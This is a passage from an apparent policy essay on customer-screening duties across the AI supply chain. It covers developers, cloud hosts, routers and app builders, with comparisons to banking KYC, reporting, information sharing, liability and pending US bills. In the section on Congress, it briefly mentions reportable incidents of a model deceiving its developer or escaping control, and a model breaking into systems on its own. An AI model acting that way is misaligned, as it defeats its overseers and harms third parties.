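The new EU ban follows the same logic. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the safeguards required by the ban could include filters and abuse detection. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance through a website, might also have to track and report misuse. Such tracking and reporting is closer to account monitoring than anything in the high-risk rules, but it doesn't require proof of identity.

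If an app is intended to make intimate images of real people, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. To do that well, the app might have to compare the photograph with a live selfie of that person, who may not be the user.

The ban also depends heavily on app builders, because someone who makes such an image for private purposes isn't a deployer under the Act, though other criminal laws may apply. The ban is three days old, so there is no record of compliance yet.

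Developers' rules on age vary. Google forbids apps that under-18s are likely to use. Anthropic allows products for minors but expects safeguards, and suggests age verification as one. It says it will periodically audit organisations that offer these products and may close the accounts of those that keep breaking the rules. California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, gives extra protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors. An operator that never asks users their age will know of fewer minors, so a law of this kind should also protect users whom the operator ought to have known were minors.

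### Exemptions for small firms

The EU mostly gives small firms lighter duties instead of exempting them. The 2026 amendments extended several concessions to "small mid-caps", companies too large for the usual definition of a small business but with fewer than 750 employees. The amendments also softened a duty to train staff about AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies.

Headcount would be a poor basis for exempting app builders from customer checks. One person with a rented server can run a relay for thousands of customers, and a front company needs no employees. An exemption based on size would cover many of the firms that barred users are most likely to choose, much as the American real-estate exemption covered the professionals who handled cash sales.

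Volume is a better measure, but a customer can split its usage across several apps. Suppose the law exempted any app that used fewer than 10 million tokens a day. Someone with 50 front companies could obtain nearly 500 million tokens a day, or about 180 billion a year, which falls within the estimated range for the three campaigns that Anthropic caught. To prevent this, the law would have to combine the usage of apps with the same beneficial owner, and a developer would have to look for accounts that behave alike.

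Very small builders could still make users log in, perhaps through a Google or Facebook account as OpenAI suggests, attach a stable user label to each request, and suspend users the model developer warns them about. They could also tell the developer who owns the company. A student who built a chat window could do all of this in an afternoon. The developer would verify the owner, because a dishonest builder can't be trusted to report on itself.

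An app builder, like a small router, should lose the exemption from fuller checks when it wants to offer restricted capabilities. If it can't afford to verify the users of those capabilities, it can still sell the rest of its product.

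## Joining the duties together

In the opening example, a woman's request for help with computer scripts passes from a small company's app through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs Anthropic's Claude. Only the app builder can learn who she is. AWS can read her words but doesn't know who wrote them, and Anthropic sees neither her words nor her identity. A law that enlists all these firms has to specify what each one does and how they share what they find.

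### Four ways to divide the work

A law could make one firm responsible for the whole check. If the law chose the developer, Anthropic would have to require people to apply to it before using Claude through AWS, as it already does for cyber work on some platforms. But the app builder has no AWS account to link to an application, so OpenRouter would have to tell AWS which customer sent each request. If the law chose the company that runs the model, AWS would check OpenRouter and read the requests. It might catch someone asking for malware, but it would know nothing about the builder or the woman. Making one firm responsible would avoid duplicate checks, but no other firm would make up for its mistakes.

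A full check at every link could mean that each firm checks only its direct customer, which takes four checks: Anthropic checks AWS, AWS checks OpenRouter, OpenRouter checks the builder and the builder checks the woman. It could also mean that each firm checks everyone below it. Anthropic would then do four checks, AWS three, OpenRouter two and the builder one, for a total of ten. A chain of n firms would need n(n + 1)/2 checks. The woman would show her passport four times, and one good forgery could pass every check. For the free app with 20,000 users, checking every user four times would cost $120,000 instead of $30,000.

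Duties could also rise with the capability and volume that a firm sells. While the woman asks for ordinary scripts, the builder would only have to make her log in and attach a label to her requests. If she wanted help breaking into networks, somebody would have to verify her identity first. If the app started sending millions of requests, OpenRouter would have to check the builder more closely. This approach spares most people an identity check, but it misses a barred company that wants help with a spreadsheet, and it misses a distillation campaign spread over thousands of small accounts. It also sets only how much checking a request needs, so lawmakers would still have to decide who does it.

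The remaining option is to put the duty on whoever contracts with the end user and require the firms upstream to check that intermediary. The builder would identify the woman, OpenRouter would inspect how the builder checks its users, and AWS would inspect OpenRouter, much as a correspondent bank inspects a respondent. She would show her passport only once. But if the builder is a front for a barred company, it will produce records of users who don't exist, and AWS will find out only if OpenRouter verifies those records. Without tiers, the rule would also require every recipe app to ask its users for passports.

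| Arrangement | Who identifies the woman | What firms repeat | Who can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper (AWS) | Nobody | Nothing | Anyone whose requests look harmless |
| Full check of direct customers | The app builder | Nothing | Users of an app that checks carelessly |
| Full check of everyone below | All four firms | Her passport check, four times | Anyone with a good forgery |
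| Duties that rise with capability and volume | Somebody, if she wants restricted help | Depends on who has the duty | Barred users and distillers below the thresholds |
| Duty on the end user's supplier, with checks on that supplier | The app builder | Little | Customers of a front company |

### Relying on somebody else's check

One check can serve several firms only if the law lets them rely on it. Under FATF's standards, a bank may let another firm identify a customer, find the beneficial owner and ask what the account is for. The bank must get this information immediately, be able to obtain the supporting documents on request, and make sure that somebody supervises the other firm. The bank still has to monitor the account itself.

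FATF leaves the bank responsible if the other firm did the check badly. But American regulators don't hold the bank responsible if its reliance was reasonable, the other firm has a federal regulator and its own anti-money-laundering programme, and that firm certifies every year that it is doing the work.

Suppose the app builder accepts a crudely forged passport, OpenRouter relies on the builder's check, and AWS relies on OpenRouter. Under FATF's approach, AWS would be responsible for the failed check even though it never saw the passport, so it might repeat every check or refuse to serve routers with small customers. Under the American approach, AWS would have a reason to collect certificates and ask few questions.

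A law could instead penalise each firm for its own mistake. It would penalise the builder for accepting a forgery that a careful person would have spotted, OpenRouter for never testing the builder, and AWS for never testing OpenRouter. A regulator could send test customers through the chain to see where they got in. Such a law would be harder to administer than one that penalises a single firm for every firm's mistakes, but it would give no firm a reason to repeat a check that another has done properly.

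Routers and app builders wouldn't qualify under the American rule, because no agency supervises their customer checks. For now an AI company could reasonably rely on checks by another large developer, an audited router or a specialist such as Persona. But if a Chinese group buys a British app builder the day after OpenRouter verifies its owner, AWS will be relying on a check that names the previous owner. Each check therefore needs an expiry date, and the firm that made it should have to tell the firms relying on it when it learns of a change.

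### What should travel with a request

A payment normally carries the sender's identity with it, so banks along the route don't have to ask one another who sent the money. Since 1996, American banks have had to include the sender's name, address and account number with most transfers of $3,000 or more. A bank in the middle of the route must forward the details it receives. Each bank can then compare the names with a sanctions list.

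AI requests carry much less information. AWS can use the app builder's label to tell that 500 requests came from the same user, if OpenRouter includes that label in the hash it sends. AWS can't tell from the hash whether anyone has verified that user.

Along with the code for the user, a request could state which firm verified her, how thoroughly and when, without naming her. AWS could then refuse to analyse malware for unverified users, and ask the builder for a user's identity only if something serious happened. For country bans, the request could also state where the customer's ultimate owner is based. The firm that holds the name would have to check it against sanctions lists, because no firm further up the chain could.

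The banking rule depends on every bank forwarding the details honestly. Lloyds TSB, a British bank, agreed in 2009 to forfeit $350 million after removing information from payment messages so that American banks would not notice customers from sanctioned countries. A relay has an even stronger reason to cheat. If the verifying firm signed each code digitally, a relay couldn't invent one, but it could still rent a code from a real person. AWS might notice if requests carrying one person's code started arriving all day from 30 countries.

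A threshold is also harder to set for requests than for payments. A $50 transfer can't finance much, but a request for help with a pathogen may be only 20 words long. The threshold would have to depend on the capability the customer wants and on how much the account uses over time.

If a user had the same code in every app, AI companies could connect what she tells a medical app with what she does at work. Giving her a separate code for each app would prevent this but would also hide a campaign that used many apps. The firm that verifies users could keep the codes separate and compare them only when a host had evidence of coordination, but it would then hold a very sensitive database.

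### Reports about customers

Anthropic cut off Claude access for users whose work looked close to bioweapons research, but they could still try another company's model. A report to the authorities might lead to an investigation. AI and cloud companies already report some users. Heim and colleagues note that compute providers are legally required to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

American banks normally have 30 days after detecting a suspicious transaction to report it. The law protects them from being sued over the report and forbids them to tell the customer about it. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

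The volume is high partly because a bank loses little by filing an unnecessary report and may pay a large fine for missing a necessary one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) models this and finds that when fines for missed reports are too high, banks report so many harmless transactions that investigators can no longer pick out the important ones. It proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement had followed up a median of about 4% of their reports. That probably understates how useful the reports are, because an investigator can search the database without contacting the bank.

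An AI company with the same incentives would also send a flood of reports. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a company that reported every flagged account would send more than 10,000 reports, only 180 of them about dangerous people. The rest would be about innocent customers, who would end up in a government file, perhaps along with their conversations.

A narrower duty to report would apply only after staff had reviewed an account and closed it for something on a short list, such as attempted work on a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. A developer could report a distillation campaign and its 24,000 accounts in one filing instead of 24,000. The regulator could fine companies that had no proper review process, but not those that reviewed an account and misjudged it. Authorities should also tell companies which reports helped, so that reviewers can learn from them.

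AI regulators should be wary of copying the secrecy rule. It prevents a suspect from destroying evidence, but it also leaves an innocent customer unable to answer an accusation. It would help to let the company tell the customer about the accusation after a set period, unless an investigator objected.

### Sharing signals between competitors

The router customer who divided 60,000 nearly identical prompts between Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud would look unremarkable to each of them. CNAS proposes an industry forum where such companies could compare signals within minutes or hours. It models the forum on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist images and videos. When one member recognises a file, the others can use its hash to find copies without receiving the file itself.

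Text is harder to match because an ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, and a distiller can have a model reword every prompt. Members could instead hash small pieces of a prompt. A 40-word prompt contains 36 runs of five consecutive words, and changing one word in the middle affects only five of them, so the other 31 hashes would still match. That would catch a template with a few words swapped but not a thorough rewrite. It would also reveal more about customers, because short phrases are easy to guess. A member could hash millions of common ones and reconstruct part of what another company's customer wrote.

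CNAS suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have begun to share some information. xAI wasn't a member when CNAS published its proposal in June, and CNAS wants the forum to admit American routers as well. OpenRouter would be especially useful, because only a router could identify the customer behind a match. Smaller developers would get public guidance from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The National Security Agency would tell companies which Chinese organisations were behind particular accounts and servers.

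The Stored Communications Act, an American law, limits what companies that store or carry communications may disclose, but how it applies to AI companies is unsettled. CNAS wants federal guidance confirming that account details, network addresses, patterns of use and hashed prompts fall within the Act's exceptions. Most of these may not need guidance, because the Act mainly restricts giving records to the government and lets a company give records other than content to "any person other than a governmental entity". Hashed prompts are harder, because a court might treat a hash as content if someone can recover a phrase from it. A company may voluntarily disclose content to protect its own rights or property, with a customer's consent, or to the government in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Routine reports containing prompts would need clearer authority from Congress.

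The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, since the information is technical and doesn't reveal prices. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an antitrust exemption. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft bill in June 2026 would have extended the exemption through fiscal 2035. CNAS wants similar antitrust guidance for distillation, because a distiller can misuse a commercial service without breaking into anything.

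Under antitrust law, sharing evidence is much easier to defend than agreeing on how to respond to it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each saw the same evidence and separately closed a start-up's accounts, they would probably be safe. If they agreed to shut out a company that was also developing a rival model, it could accuse them of a boycott. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about "frontier model risks" (WTFVote, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Distillation poses a security risk and also harms developers commercially, so the bill's definition of risk will matter.

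Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hashed email address is still personal data to a company that can match it to a customer, and companies would share hashed addresses to make such matches. The GDPR treats preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, so European companies could probably share signals if they kept the data to a minimum. It is stricter about data on suspected crimes, and gives people rights against important decisions made entirely by software. A duty in EU law would give companies a firmer basis for sharing than a voluntary forum can. An American statute wouldn't, because the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or member state law.

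Lists of bad accounts can also harm innocent people. A relay may have opened an account with a stolen passport, and a ban on that name then falls on the passport's owner. Cifas, a British body whose members share records of fraud, requires members to have evidence strong enough to take to the police before they file a record. Even then, a record can last six years and lead to someone losing a bank account. AI companies could treat a match as a reason to check a customer more closely, and remove entries that nobody renews.

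### Who pays when a check fails

Suppose a router's customers would do $2 million of harm a year if it checked nobody. A standard check costs $400,000 and reduces the harm to $1.2 million. An extra check costs another $100,000 and reduces it to $900,000. The extra check is worth having, because it prevents $300,000 of harm. Whether the router adds it depends on the liability rule:

| What the router pays in a year | No check | Standard check | Standard and extra checks |
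|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | $1.4 million |
| Negligence, if the court expects the extra check | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | $0.5 million |
| Safe harbour for firms that follow the standard | $2.0 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |

Strict liability leads the router to add the extra check, and so does negligence, unless the court has never heard of the check. A safe harbour protects any firm that follows a set standard, so the router does only what the standard requires and leaves out the extra check.

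This assumes that the router can pay. Suppose the $2 million expected loss comes from a 1% chance of a $200 million disaster, and the router owns only $3 million. It can lose at most $3 million, so its own expected loss is $30,000 and even the standard check isn't worth buying. Small firms would therefore also need to face fines for skipping checks, or carry compulsory insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect them.

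A safe harbour lets a small company find out in advance what it has to do, and gives it less reason to drop every customer who looks unusual. But the standard may fall behind the methods of the people it is meant to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties. A narrower safe harbour could end as soon as a firm receives a specific warning about a customer, and the regulator could revise the standard every year.

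American legislators are mostly interested in making developers liable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. In September, Senate negotiators considered a broader duty of care for AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If only developers can be sued, a router has little reason to check its customers unless developers demand it by contract.

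### The bills before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main federal proposals, which all concentrate on developers.

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Firms it would mainly bind | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July, since revised by Trahan | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, in the July text | Published safety frameworks and independent verifiers |
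| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Schiff | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from three House members | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding safety standards |

None of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would require anyone to screen customers. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists what a developer's safety framework must cover. The list includes risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of the model's parameters and incident response, but not customers' identities.

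The bill's reporting duty wouldn't fill the gap. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A distillation campaign wouldn't count, because it copies a model's answers and leaves the parameters alone. An attempt to design a weapon wouldn't count either if the developer blocked it in time. Developers that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

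The July definition also depends on who trained the model. If Amazon trained a large enough model of its own, it would be a frontier developer, but running Claude for other people wouldn't make it one. OpenRouter and the app builder would have no duties.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to influencing customer checks, because the government would set safety standards that models must meet. A regulator might require verified access to dangerous capabilities in such a standard, or make it a condition of approval under the MONITOR Act. Either way the duty would fall on the developer, which would have to pass it on by contract. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability fits a case where a model breaks into a company's systems on its own, but it may not cover an attack that a customer asked for.

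States could go further, because none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". California could pass a customer-screening duty like the one for computing clusters in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and extend it to routers.

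A federal agency couldn't safely extend these duties to routers by reinterpreting a law about developers, because a router could bring the same kind of challenge that defeated FinCEN's real-estate rule in *Flowers*. CNAS argues that the Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over access through cloud services and APIs. But that bill concerns remote access to controlled items, and a router might argue that its customers only receive text. Congress could avoid this dispute by naming the activity it wants to cover, such as forwarding other people's requests to a model, and stating which checks the regulator may require.
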